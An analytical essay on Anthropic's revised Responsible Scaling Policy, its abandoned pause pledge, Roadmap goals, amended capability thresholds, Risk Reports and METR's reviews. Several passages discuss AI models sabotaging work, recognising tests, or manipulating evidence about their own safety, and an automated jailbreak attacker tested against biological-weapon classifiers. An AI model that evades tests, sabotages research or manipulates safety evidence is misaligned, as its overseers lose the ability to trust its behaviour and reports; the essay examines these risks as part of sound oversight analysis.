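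Anthropic could have limited a pause in a similar way, for example by promising to delay a model by up to three months if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. It might sometimes waste three months, but it would know the maximum delay when it made the promise. Karnofsky could reply that three months is a long time in this industry, and that keeping even a limited promise can divert effort from something more useful. But these objections are about how much a limited promise would set Anthropic back, which is easier to weigh than the possibility of stopping for years.

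### Promises that cost something to keep

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, asked Anthropic's staff when they had decided that the commitments depended on favourable conditions. In an exchange that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces, he argued that the whole point of a commitment is that people can rely on it when conditions are unfavourable. If Anthropic will pause only when it would have chosen to pause anyway, a promise to pause adds very little.

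A commenter on Karnofsky's post, who had inside knowledge of Anthropic but did not claim to speak for it, came close to accepting this. The commenter thought that a written policy alone would not make an AI company pause, and that if a company did pause, it would be for the same reasons that had made it want to write the policy.

Another commenter replied by comparing Anthropic's promise to nuclear deterrence. Once an enemy has launched its missiles, retaliation does no good, so a country that waits until then to decide may not retaliate. The threat works if the country has convincingly bound itself beforehand, and then nobody has to carry it out. The commenter said it had always been obvious that pausing in the middle of a race would look like a mistake. The promise was supposed to help keep the race from reaching that point.

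The argument is right that, as in the flood plain example, the best choice in the moment can differ from the best policy to be known for. But the comparison with deterrence fails, because retaliation harms the attacker and so gives the attacker a reason to hold back, while a pause by Anthropic would harm Anthropic and help the companies still racing. If those companies believed that Anthropic would stop whatever they did, they would have one less reason to stop too. A promise to hold back if they also did would give them a better incentive, and the appendix of version 3.0 is closer to that than the 2023 pledge was.

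The old promise could have worked more gently, by reassuring companies that feared Anthropic would overtake them or by setting an example. Eleven other companies adopted similar frameworks. But an example is much weaker than a threat, and even the commenter who raised deterrence was unsure that a credible promise would have prevented the race.

Karnofsky had said that the prospect of a pause put pressure on the people assessing Anthropic's models. A commenter called aysja replied that the tension between commercial success and safety would only grow as AI became more powerful. The commenter thought that Karnofsky's admission cast serious doubt on Anthropic's ability to govern itself, and that the company had responded by committing itself to even less.

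Karnofsky answered that he had meant psychological pressure, not orders from executives. He said that people often feel pressure not to admit they were wrong, and that this doesn't show an organisation is badly governed. He also rejected the idea that a stricter promise is always less reckless.

Karnofsky is right that feeling pressure doesn't prove anything about how people acted. But the source of the pressure makes little difference to aysja's point, because the traditional case for precommitment is about this kind of pressure. *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it* (Elster 2003) discusses the claim that people precommit by making a calm decision to prevent heated ones later. If Anthropic's later decisions were going to be heated, that was a reason to settle some of them in 2023. Karnofsky's better defence is that the company had settled them badly.

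### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Anthropic's public statements from 2023 to 2025 can be read as either binding or non-binding commitments. The Responsible Scaling Policy's wording on pausing favours the binding reading. So does the launch announcement on LessWrong, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which an employee opened by expressing delight that Anthropic had "formally committed" to the policy.

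The board's power of amendment and the escape clauses support the looser reading. Dario Amodei said at the British government's AI safety summit in November 2023 that such policies were a prototype for regulation, and that Anthropic's first attempt was almost certainly imperfect. That suggests he expected revisions, but his audience would not have learned from it that the commitment to pause might be dropped.

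Employees were apparently much less ambiguous in private. Oliver Habryka writes in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound them to a mast. He had been asking about an earlier assurance that Anthropic would not push forward the frontier of AI capabilities, which he thought the company had already broken. Many employees disputed this, but in almost every conversation they told him that the RSP was an explicit commitment and that he should hold Anthropic to its thresholds.

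By his account, they said that Anthropic would revise the policy as it learned more, but not that the policy applied only if every other company adopted something similar. Mowshowitz quotes Ruben Bloom, who describes the same sequence. Bloom says that Anthropic employees told him in 2022 that the company would not push the frontier, and that after that assurance lapsed, the RSP became the reason to trust the company.

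In one of these exchanges, which took place in public, a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, replied that the conditions under which the company "commits to pausing" were very clear, and he called such criticism lazy. After Anthropic rewrote the policy, he said he had only been explaining what its conditions were and had not claimed that the company would never change them.

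Habryka compared this to a website that assures a worried user it will never share private messages, then changes its privacy policy a week later and shares them. Hubinger's defence holds if his words are read literally, but the critic had asked what Anthropic would do, and few readers would have guessed from the answer that the company might rewrite the rule.

Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, considers that exchange a poor example but largely accepts the complaint. He wrote that much of version 1.0, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, presented a "much more ironclad view" of the commitments than version 3.0 does. He called this poor judgement that deserves criticism, and included himself in that criticism. He exempted Karnofsky, whom he considers to have been consistent throughout.

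Ó hÉigeartaigh had also asked whether Anthropic used the apparent firmness of its promises to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety, argue for voluntary commitments over stricter laws, and possibly raise money. Thomas expected that some employees had used it to dismiss critics. He said the policy definitely played some role in recruitment, though he thought talk of not pushing the frontier mattered more. He said the purpose of the voluntary commitments had been to get such commitments into law by showing that they worked. He declined to discuss internal fundraising. He also disclosed that from January 2025, more than a year before the public learned of it, staff had wide access to early discussion of something like version 3.0.

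Karnofsky is less convinced that people relied on the promise. When aysja wrote that many had made career decisions because of it, he guessed that there was some truth in this, but said he had seen few specifics about who promised what and who acted on it. He also disagreed that people should have expected only minor adjustments. He said his other major projects had changed almost beyond recognition, and he would have predicted the same for a completely new way of managing risk. A commenter replied that large changes to a project are acceptable, but that dropping safety commitments is different.

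Karnofsky's own record supports him. Before joining Anthropic, he wrote a report on if-then commitments that suggested an escape clause allowing a developer to stop following its commitments if somebody who did not follow them was close to building more capable models. Habryka, who describes most of his dealings with the company on this subject as terrible, also says that Karnofsky was clear and consistent. But people deciding whether to join or support Anthropic mostly heard from others.

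By March 2025, an outside commenter on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* had predicted that Anthropic probably wouldn't pause to wait for good enough safety measures. The commenter suspected that many employees had not thought about this and expected more caution than was plausible, or even prudent given that there were other developers. The commenter warned that the way these employees talked about the policy might mislead people about what would happen.

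Anthropic did not violate its policy in February 2026, because the policy allowed amendments and the company followed the procedure for making them. But it did break a promise in the ordinary sense of the word. A company that encourages people to rely on a commitment is not fully excused by having the right to change it, and Thomas's account is good evidence that Anthropic's employees encouraged people to rely on this one. It is much less clear how many people were harmed, because almost all the testimony comes from a few well-connected critics.

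The critics Habryka and Mowshowitz both say that a company can be right to break a promise and still owe something for having made it. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it. He wants the company to stop building more powerful models and campaign for a general pause, but he thinks that stopping because of the RSP would look like self-sabotage. Mowshowitz writes that essentially nobody wants a senseless pause just because Anthropic once promised it.

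### Keeping the pledge and using the escape clause

Anthropic could also have kept the pledge and openly invoked the escape clause if a careless competitor caught up. Williams and Freund compare this with keeping the pledge and actually pausing, and with dropping the pledge and explaining why. They prefer the last option, and they think the escape clause would have given Anthropic an incentive to understate how much it was adding to the risk.

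The incentive they describe, to understate Anthropic's own share of the risk, is real. Version 3.0 weakens it but gives the company more reason to understate the overall risk. The extra reporting and approvals for arguments from marginal risk apply only if Anthropic judges that overall risk to be high, so the company can avoid them by concluding that it isn't.

Karnofsky doubted that invoking the clause would alarm anyone. He also thought that dropping the pledge at the last possible moment would do more to start a race to the bottom than a "principled revision" beforehand. Even Mowshowitz agrees with him on timing, and thinks it was better to announce the change early than to break the commitment silently later or rewrite the policy just before a release.

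The change still removed a safeguard for when nobody knows what competitors are doing. The old pledge applied until Anthropic found a careless competitor, so the company had to wait in that situation. Under version 3.0, it can continue.

Mowshowitz similarly complains that the old clause read like something to use only in an emergency, whereas Anthropic is now willing to reach the dangerous thresholds first. The difference may have been smaller in practice, because Anthropic could probably have claimed that some competitor fitted the clause. But it would have had to make that claim about a particular competitor at a particular time, and others could have challenged it.

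### What is a revisable commitment worth?

Karnofsky denies that Anthropic can revise its policy whenever it likes, pointing out that he spent a year getting version 3.0 adopted. He wants future changes to meet some resistance, though less than this one did.

No rule required the process to take a year, however. Drafting the new policy and persuading colleagues slowed it down, as did the embarrassment that everyone could foresee.

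That sort of resistance can be useful. The economist Susanne Lohmann examined a similar problem in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy*. A government wants people to believe that inflation will stay low, but also wants to be able to respond to emergencies. In her model, it appoints a central banker who is stricter about inflation than the government is, and it keeps the power to dismiss that person, though doing so would harm the government. In normal times the harm would be greater than the benefit, so the promise of low inflation is believable. In an extreme crisis the benefit would outweigh the harm, so the central banker has to give way.

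By the same reasoning, a company will keep a revisable promise as long as breaking it would hurt the company more than keeping it. Breaking the RSP would bring Anthropic criticism, loss of trust and a good deal of internal argument. That prospect was apparently enough to make the company build expensive classifiers and keep them running on its main products. It was never likely to make the company stop for years while competitors took its customers. The old policy therefore had real value for safeguards that were burdensome but bearable, and much less for the extreme case that worried its supporters most.

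The penalty for breaking a promise depends partly on how people react. Mowshowitz says public anger was the enforcement mechanism, and he objects that Karnofsky treats it as one more reason to get rid of commitments. Karnofsky has a point that too heavy a penalty would discourage companies from promising anything. But if people judged every change only on its merits, as he would like, they would learn little more from a promise than what the company currently meant to do.

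Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should now say just that. When Thomas described the company as "committed" to publishing further risk assessments, Habryka objected to the word, and Mowshowitz would replace it with "intending". Thomas suggested "committed to under this policy", but Mowshowitz rejected that too. He expects Anthropic to use its competitors' behaviour as an excuse for going ahead in nearly every case, and has promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if it ever takes a long pause that significantly hurts the company.

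Ulysses relied on his crew to keep him bound, rather than on his own reputation. Elster's chapter *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) quotes the philosopher Spinoza, who compared the crew to judges whom a king has told to disregard any unlawful order, even from the king himself. Nobody had that role in Anthropic's pledge. The board could amend it, and the Trust had no veto.

Elster came to doubt that political bodies often bind themselves. In the book's *Preface and Acknowledgments* (2000), he recalls the historian Jens Arup Seip telling him that people in politics never try to bind themselves, "only to bind others". Elster found this too stark, but closer to the truth than his own earlier view of constitutions. Version 3.0 fits the remark fairly well, since Anthropic gave up a rule for itself and recommended stricter ones for the whole industry. Karnofsky might not take that as a criticism, because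 he agrees that society cannot leave AI safety up to the companies.

A commenter on his post pointed out that the European Union already has roughly this kind of rule. Under its code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers commit to proceed with a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. An outside authority can enforce that commitment, which nobody could do with the RSP. But each developer still makes the initial judgement about its own model, using methods much like those in the policy Anthropic had just rewritten.

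## The argument for public goals in place of hard commitments

Karnofsky wants Anthropic to keep setting public targets but to choose them differently. He explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company used to ask what would make the risk from a very capable model low, and then required itself to do that, whether or not anyone knew how. For version 3.0, he and his colleagues asked what Anthropic could realistically do and which of those things would reduce risk the most.

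### What makes a good target

Karnofsky thinks a forcing function works best when its target is ambitious, achievable and robustly beneficial. He says the jailbreak protections were ambitious and achievable, but the safeguards for the highest thresholds were nowhere near achievable.

A robustly beneficial goal is one the company will still be glad it chose after it has learned more. This is hard to judge in advance, as Karnofsky's later doubts about the work on jailbreaks and model weights show. For each goal it considered, his team asked who would have to take part and whether those people thought it was doable. The team also tried to imagine situations in which it would regret the promise.

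He compares this to running a 5K, where he says he gets a better time when he tries to beat his own record than when he tries to beat the world record. This is a good point about motivation, but it leaves out how fast the runner needs to go, and a personal record may still be too slow.

Karnofsky expects safety improvements to lower the risk of disaster even if they are modest. He rejects the view that disaster is nearly certain unless companies adopt far stronger measures than anyone is on track for. Mowshowitz is much closer to that view. He thinks Anthropic's plans will fail when it matters unless training Claude to follow a written constitution basically works on its own. Anyone who agrees with him will see little value in a list of achievable projects, however well Anthropic carries them out.

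Karnofsky also expects achievable goals to do more for regulation. In his experience, policymakers care a great deal about whether a safety practice is feasible without slowing the industry down. He hopes companies will adopt more and more of these practices and that laws will then require them.

Oliver Habryka draws nearly the opposite lesson in the comments, where he describes the new policy as a switch from if-then commitments to "positive milestone setting". He thinks people worried about AI should now press for rules that take effect immediately, such as legal liability for harm or a halt to building data centres. Karnofsky replies that he has seen almost no interest in rules meant to slow AI down immediately. He may be right, but his own approach mostly leads to laws that take companies little time to comply with.

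Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) calls the Roadmap's goals "ambitious, yet achievable" and says the company expects to carry out its own plans whatever its competitors do. It uses "aspire" for the industry-wide recommendations, where Anthropic put the more demanding measures. It is therefore misleading to say that Karnofsky favours aspirational goals, although people often describe the change that way. Mowshowitz, for example, writes that the Roadmap contains "some aspirational goals on long timelines".

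Karnofsky wanted those recommendations to be something governments could enforce if the political will appeared. He has in mind a system like the US Food and Drug Administration's, in which developers would have to make the case that their risks are low but could choose how to keep them low. He still thinks stating such ideals is useful, but he objects to using them as one company's to-do list.

### Embarrassment instead of a pause

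Anthropic does not have to stop training if it misses a Roadmap goal. It publishes its goals with target dates, then reports whether it met them. All full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust see an unredacted version. Karnofsky expects a missed goal to embarrass the company, annoy its leaders and count against people in their performance reviews.

Karnofsky concedes that this is a weaker incentive than the prospect of having to stop training new models, and Anthropic's staff have discussed at length whether it will be enough. He is fairly optimistic, partly because he doesn't think the old policy ever made people put safety goals above everything else. He thinks it worked mainly because everyone in the company knew its leaders had publicly backed a goal. Anyone whose decision put the goal at risk would meet resistance, and colleagues could take the matter to someone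 more senior. He also hopes that more specific and realistic goals will motivate people better, which could make up for the lighter penalty.

The first argument doesn't show that a public goal would have been enough by itself, because under the old arrangement the goal and the possible pause existed at the same time. When staff worked on the ASL-3 safeguards, they knew both that leadership wanted them and that the policy could delay new models without them. Karnofsky watched this from inside the company and may well be right about which mattered more. He admits that he cannot be confident the Roadmap will work.

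### What happened to the first eight goals

Anthropic set eight goals in February 2026. The table gives each goal's original target date and its status on 19 October 2026, when the company last revised the list.

| Area | Goal | Target date | Position on 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Start one to three "moonshot" research projects | 1 April 2026 | Met by 2 April; follow-up goals set |
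| Security | Complete a strong majority of a list of improvements | 1 July 2027 | Open; widened on 19 October |
| Safeguards | Report on policies for keeping customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Met on 29 March; no new goal followed |
| Safeguards | Find jailbreaks better than outside testers do | 1 January 2027 | Met on 6 October |
| Safeguards | Investigate attacks with little or no human involvement | 1 January 2027 | Open |
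| Alignment | Check Claude's training and behaviour against its constitution | 1 October 2026 | Reworded on 10 July; retired on 19 October, partly unmet |
| Policy | Publish ambitious proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Recorded as met on 8 July |
| Several areas | Log all critical AI development and search the logs with AI | 1 January 2027 | Open |

By its own account, Anthropic met four goals, had three that were not yet due, and retired one. Two of the four it met were only first steps, writing an internal report and beginning work on two projects. Anthropic said in February that it was highly confident of completing both steps, and announced in April that it had.

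The report was about how long Anthropic should keep customers' data. Many customers have agreements under which the company keeps none of it, which makes misuse harder to detect. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of completed and altered goals, the company originally planned to set new goals based on the report, though the terms allowed it to announce that it wouldn't. On 5 May it announced that it would not set them. It said it had already begun a major project on data retention for certain future models, and that other internal processes would provide "adequate forcing functions".

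That may be true, but it fits badly with the case for the Roadmap. Anthropic says in version 3.0 that public goals are useful for work that can conflict with its immediate commercial priorities. Keeping data that customers want deleted is a good example of such work, and a public deadline might have helped.

One of the two moonshot projects was a small mock-up of how the company would work under extreme security, with isolated networks and physical controls. The other was provable inference, which signs a model's output so that Anthropic can tell which weights produced it. If attackers secretly altered a model, for instance to sabotage Anthropic's work, Anthropic could use the signatures to detect the change.

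Anthropic planned to finish the first phase of the mock-up, an inventory of what it would need and an estimate of the costs, by 15 May. Ten days before then, it moved the deadline to 30 September because it wanted the same people to work on the broader list of security improvements. It also said early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible in the next one to two years, when powerful AI might arrive.

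Anthropic has promised to "strive to avoid" making goals less ambitious simply because it cannot achieve them. That rule allows it to weaken a goal because its priorities have changed, and Karnofsky had criticised the old policy for neglecting unglamorous security work. But outsiders must rely on the company's own account of which reason it had.

By October, Anthropic had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would slow its work and had drawn up the inventory, but it had put little effort into the physical controls. Its provable inference prototype was running on its production systems. It was also signing all the text its models produced for internal use, and the signatures had already exposed one harmless fault. Anthropic concluded that it had "broadly achieved the second goal in full", a puzzling grade because "broadly" and "in full" conflict. Anthropic's Frontier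 Red Team web page links to a public write-up of provable inference, so outside experts can examine at least that project.

Anthropic had promised policymakers proposals with requirements that grow stricter as models become more dangerous. It suggested that the strictest rules might look more like those for nuclear energy or finance than those for software. A week after the target date, it said its Advanced AI Framework had met the goal. In October it added two policy goals: a proposal on giving independent evaluators deeper access to AI companies, due on 15 December, and a framework on the pace of AI development, due in January.

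### The retired alignment goal

Anthropic did worst on alignment. It had promised to keep the public version of Claude's constitution up to date, and to check a representative sample of its training data and rewards for serious conflicts with the constitution. It had also promised to test the arguments behind its assessments of Claude's behaviour thoroughly. One way to do that is to deliberately train a model to misbehave and see whether the assessment catches it.

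In July, Anthropic reworded its deadline for publishing updates to the constitution. The deadline had been 90 days after a "relevant internal update" and is now 90 days after the deployment of a model trained on the new text. Anthropic called this a clarification, but it will often make the deadline later.

The company retired the whole goal on 19 October, eighteen days after its target date. It had kept the constitution current, and all its recent system cards (the reports it publishes with new models) included evidence from inside the models. But it had tested its alignment arguments less extensively than planned, and it had stopped routinely checking training data against the constitution because those checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed.

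Dropping a check that finds nothing can be sensible, and this is the sort of flexibility Karnofsky wanted. The shortfall in testing is harder to excuse. Anthropic had expressed high confidence in the parts of its alignment assessments that did not involve studying the model's internals, and it gave no reason for doing less of this testing than planned. From outside, this looks much like what Anthropic had promised to avoid, which was weakening a goal because it had failed to carry it out.

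The timing matters because Anthropic planned the list around an expected danger. In the October edition of the Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) still considers it plausible that AI could automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027, and still expects to be carrying out systematic alignment audits by then. But it no longer has a dated alignment goal, only a plan to keep publishing updates to the constitution while it reconsiders which goals would be most effective. The main security goal is not due until July 2027.

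### Testing Claude against the bug bounty

The best evidence for Karnofsky's theory is Anthropic's goal of finding jailbreaks at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty programme combined. The work was to focus on the classifiers for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic was only moderately confident of succeeding by 1 January 2027 because this was a research problem.

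It finished on 6 October 2026. Anthropic built an automated attacker and compared it with the people who took part in its bounties between 20 April and 11 September. Both attacked three generations of the classifiers Anthropic used in its products, with the same eight questions about biological weapons. For each of the 24 combinations of question and classifier, Anthropic compared the automated attacker's result with the best human submission. The automated attacker won 23 times and tied once. It took 24 to 48 hours, whereas the bounties ran for weeks or months.

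This was a demanding comparison in one respect, because the system had to match the best participant each time. Anthropic had also announced its general aim before these bounties began, but in February it had said only that it would judge whether its own findings were "more substantial in aggregate". It published the specific comparison along with the result, so readers can't rule out that another reasonable measure would have given a less favorable result.

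Anthropic also tested only the biological classifiers, although the goal had mentioned chemical weapons. The 24 combinations reuse eight questions, so they are not independent trials. Comparing only the best attacks ignores variety. A large group of people might find five unrelated weaknesses where a machine finds one very good attack, and a defender needs to know about all of them. Anthropic says it will publish a more detailed account, which could resolve some of these doubts.

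A better attacker makes Claude safer only once Anthropic uses the attacker's findings to improve the classifiers. The result doesn't show how much dangerous information either side extracted, so it doesn't measure how well the classifiers work.

Even so, Anthropic solved a research problem nearly three months early without any threat of a pause. Karnofsky had predicted that an ambitious but achievable goal would have this effect. But the goal may have been easier than Anthropic thought, or the company might have built the system anyway, since it had obvious uses and AI was improving quickly.

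### Choosing and grading one's own goals

Williams and Freund object that Anthropic is "grading its own homework" because it sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They still think the Roadmap is valuable because its specific near-term goals let outsiders judge how realistic Anthropic's plans are, which the vague higher levels of the old policy did not.

The record supports both their points. Anthropic's archive keeps the original wording of each altered goal, usually with a statement of how confident it was, so anyone can see that it did less alignment testing than it promised. It even logged the correction of a mistyped date. But Anthropic alone decided that it had met four of its goals, and outsiders cannot see any of the work on the data retention report.

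A company that expects to be embarrassed when it misses a goal also has a reason to choose easy ones, which it can defend as "achievable". One missed goal out of eight doesn't count against Karnofsky's theory, since never missing any would suggest that Anthropic was aiming too low. But the miss seems to have had few consequences, which is a bigger problem for the theory. Anthropic published a paragraph of explanation and took the goal off the list. Its leaders may have been annoyed and someone's performance review may have suffered, but nobody outside the company can check. Public embarrassment also depends on people reading the updates.

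Mowshowitz says it would be fine in principle to combine flexible goals with hard commitments, but he thinks version 3.0 contains no hard commitments. He concludes that everything depends on trusting Anthropic. He likes some details of the Roadmap but writes that even the ambitious goals "don't seem ambitious" given the dangers they are meant to address.

He is right that missing a goal cannot delay a model. Karnofsky's case against rigid promises fairly defends this for any single security goal, since such goals compete for the same staff. It is a weaker defence of having no penalty for all eight goals together. Anthropic could have promised a total number of staff or amount of money for the goals while letting itself swap one goal for another, much as Williams and Freund suggest.

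### Could other companies copy only the form?

Williams and Freund also worry that other developers will cite Anthropic's example when they weaken their commitments, without adding anything like the Roadmap or the Risk Reports. A company could also publish both documents but put very little into them.

Karnofsky concedes that nothing in the policy's text forces either document to be good, and that the flexibility to do the right thing also lets a company do nothing. He doesn't think better drafting would solve this. He believes people don't yet understand AI risk well enough to write detailed rules that would improve a company where nobody cares about safety, and that such rules would run into the same problems as Anthropic's old policy.

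He relies instead on comparisons between companies. He used to expect companies to compete over the text of their policies and behave better as a result. He now expects companies to adopt policies, committed employees at some of them to do good work, and the other companies to feel pressure to match it. Outsiders can encourage this by comparing companies' actual Roadmaps and Risk Reports. He says how much pressure they can apply depends on how worried people are about AI in general.

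But Karnofsky expects the other companies to match only the "visible aspects" of the good work, and the most visible aspect of a Roadmap is a list of goals marked complete. A careless developer could set ten easy goals, meet them all, and appear more reliable than Anthropic. Detecting this requires knowing how hard each goal was and how well the company did the work, which is difficult without access to the company.

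There is no good evidence so far that any other developer has adopted the model. In March 2026 Williams and Freund said they hoped others would publish Roadmaps and Risk Reports, and in October Anthropic still hoped others would publish Roadmaps. Neither Williams and Freund nor Anthropic named a company that had done so.

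## The new rules in use, March to October 2026

Anthropic amended its new policy four times between April and July 2026. On balance, the changes loosened the policy, mainly by making two of the four capability thresholds harder to reach, though they also gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust more say over outside reviews. Version 3.4 was still the latest on 6 November, when Cotra discussed its wording in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

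| Version | In force from | Main changes | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 2 April | The AI research threshold requires AI progress to double, not just researchers' productivity; Anthropic states that it is free to pause | Slightly looser |
| 3.2 | 29 April | The Trust can request outside reviews, must approve the reviewers and gets regular briefings | Tighter |
| 3.3 | 26 May | The novel weapons threshold requires AI that can stand in for scarce experts, but covers less destructive weapons | Mostly looser |
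| 3.4 | 8 July | Progress must also be twice as fast as the best earlier pace; fewer staff see full Risk Reports; Anthropic must disclose each redaction | Mostly looser |

### How Anthropic moved two thresholds

The policy's strictest duties, including the duty to delay when Anthropic is in the lead, apply only to highly capable models, meaning those past the threshold for automated AI research.

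Version 3.0 set the threshold at compressing two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the pace of AI progress or the productivity of researchers. In version 3.1, Anthropic chose the pace of progress, which is harder to double because doubling research effort does not necessarily double progress. It also replaced the 2018–2024 baseline with the pace it would expect without significant help from AI. Models could also meet the threshold by replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic called its April edits mostly clarifications, but said in the changelog that the change to this threshold involved "some substantive changes".

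In July, Anthropic added the condition that progress must also be twice as fast as the fastest extended progress it has seen without significant help from AI, measured over at least three generations of models.

Suppose that AI capabilities rose by at most 10 points a year on some scale before AI helped much with research. Suppose also that gains have since become harder, so that the pace would now be 6 points a year without AI's help but is 14 with it. Under the April wording, the threshold is met if the other conditions hold, because AI's help has more than doubled the pace, from 6 to 14. Under the July wording, the pace would have to reach 20, twice the earlier maximum.

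Anthropic's reason is that it wants to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. If AI's help only offsets a slowdown elsewhere, progress may continue at a steady rate. This is a fair reading of the original purpose, but a company in that position would still rely on AI for much of its research, and several of the safeguards Anthropic recommends at this threshold address that reliance.

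The threshold for novel weapons now requires AI that can substitute for scarce experts, meaning world-leading specialists who number perhaps a few hundred. The team using the AI would already have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes. Since May the threshold has also covered weapons with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19, rather than only far worse ones.

The Next Web reported that Anthropic thinks its models may already give such attackers significant help. The models might therefore have met the old threshold, unless that help did not extend to weapons far worse than COVID-19. Meeting the threshold would not have required Anthropic to stop anything, but the company would have had to extend its existing protections to more uses of its models and discuss publicly whether it met the much stricter standard it recommends to the industry.

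Anthropic also narrowed its reporting on models that only its own staff use. Under version 3.1, a Risk Report covered such a model if it posed significant new risks under any of the four thresholds. Under version 3.4, only risks from misalignment and automated research count. This leaves out an internal model that is unusually good at designing weapons, though few people would have the access to misuse it.

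### What the Risk Reports concluded

Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage by its models and the risk from automated research as very low in its February 2026 Risk Report, then raised both ratings to low in its August report. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) notes that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents as its reason for raising the estimate for misalignment, the danger that a model acts on harmful goals of its own.

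These ratings measure absolute risk, so Anthropic could not lower them by pointing to what competitors were doing. In February it wrote that its rating for automated research would still hold if every developer had models and practices like its own.

By August, Anthropic's staff were using AI far more heavily in their research. Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code going into the company's production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Anthropic thought AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Its clearest tests were no longer useful because models were already getting top scores.

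In discussing misalignment in the August report, Anthropic argues that its models probably cannot do much in secret, that the bad behaviour it knows about is unlikely to cause great harm, and that its models are very unlikely to have a severe flaw that affects everything they do and that Anthropic doesn't know about. If there were such a flaw, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The low rating therefore depends heavily on there being no such flaw.

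Anthropic draws on four kinds of evidence for that: its experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, the way it trained the new models, and its tests of them. It thinks each makes a hidden flaw unlikely or somewhat unlikely. Together they might well justify "very unlikely", but less so if they share a weakness. One possible shared weakness, which Anthropic lists among its limitations, is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If so, its tests of both old and new models could be too reassuring.

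The report also includes Claude's review of this assessment. Claude may catch mistakes, but its review can hardly count as independent. Anthropic itself warns in the policy that advanced AI systems might manipulate the evidence about their own safety.

No decision in this period appears to have relied on an argument about marginal risk. Anthropic rated the absolute risks as low, so it did not need that argument, and nothing triggered the requirement for the board and the Trust to approve a report.

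### What outside reviewers disputed

METR did the main published reviews under a pilot arrangement. Anthropic went further than its policy, which requires outside review only for reports on highly capable models.

METR looked first at the February section on automated research. It agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but largely because of evidence from outside Anthropic's report. METR had tested the model itself, and months of public use had produced no credible account of the model automating research in a dangerous field. Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

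Anthropic's main evidence was a survey of 16 employees, which METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) criticizes in detail. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. Anthropic would therefore have recorded the same result whether all 16 employees thought there was a 40 percent chance or thought it was impossible.

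Five employees at first chose a higher answer. Anthropic sent them follow-up messages and then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR found no reason to think Anthropic had pressed the employees hard, though it saw only summaries of the exchanges. It still worried that people would feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey.

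The survey also gives some support to Karnofsky's complaint about the old policy. Anthropic ran it while that policy was in force, and told staff at the top of the survey that it was one of the main inputs on whether the model needed the next level of safeguards. METR thought this could nudge people towards lower estimates, the same kind of pressure Karnofsky had described from inside the company. Removing the penalty for crossing a threshold may reduce that pressure, but the questionnaire would still not distinguish 1 percent from 49 percent.

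METR's larger objection was that AI could greatly speed up AI research without fully automating it. People might still choose the research direction while AI systems wrote the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results. Showing that a model cannot replace a researcher does not rule out such a speed-up.

METR began reviewing the February report on 6 March, only after Anthropic had published it, and released its findings on 8 May. By then Anthropic had announced a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the review covered. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review but did not use it. In March, METR (2026) had separately reviewed an unredacted copy of a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6.

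METR also did two reviews of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe one of them, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could again have vetoed the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's checks.

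The other review went much deeper, because METR was also studying how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research and had extensive access to private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold for automated research.

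Anthropic had written publicly that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR used figures in the private version to calculate a factor of 1.97, very close to the threshold, and thought the public version understated the acceleration. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

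In a separate study, METR estimated that the current pace was about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times and says METR thought AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study or see its unredacted version, concluded from the study that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold.

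The range is too wide to treat 1.97 as reliably below 2. The July rewording may also have mattered a great deal. Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had increased the pace in 2025, and believed that AI had since been a key factor in sustaining the faster pace. If so, the pace without AI would by now have been lower than the 2025 pace. The acceleration would look larger if measured against that lower pace alone, as the April wording required. Anthropic changed the wording one week before the date on which the August assessment was based.

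### Mythos Preview and the duty to delay

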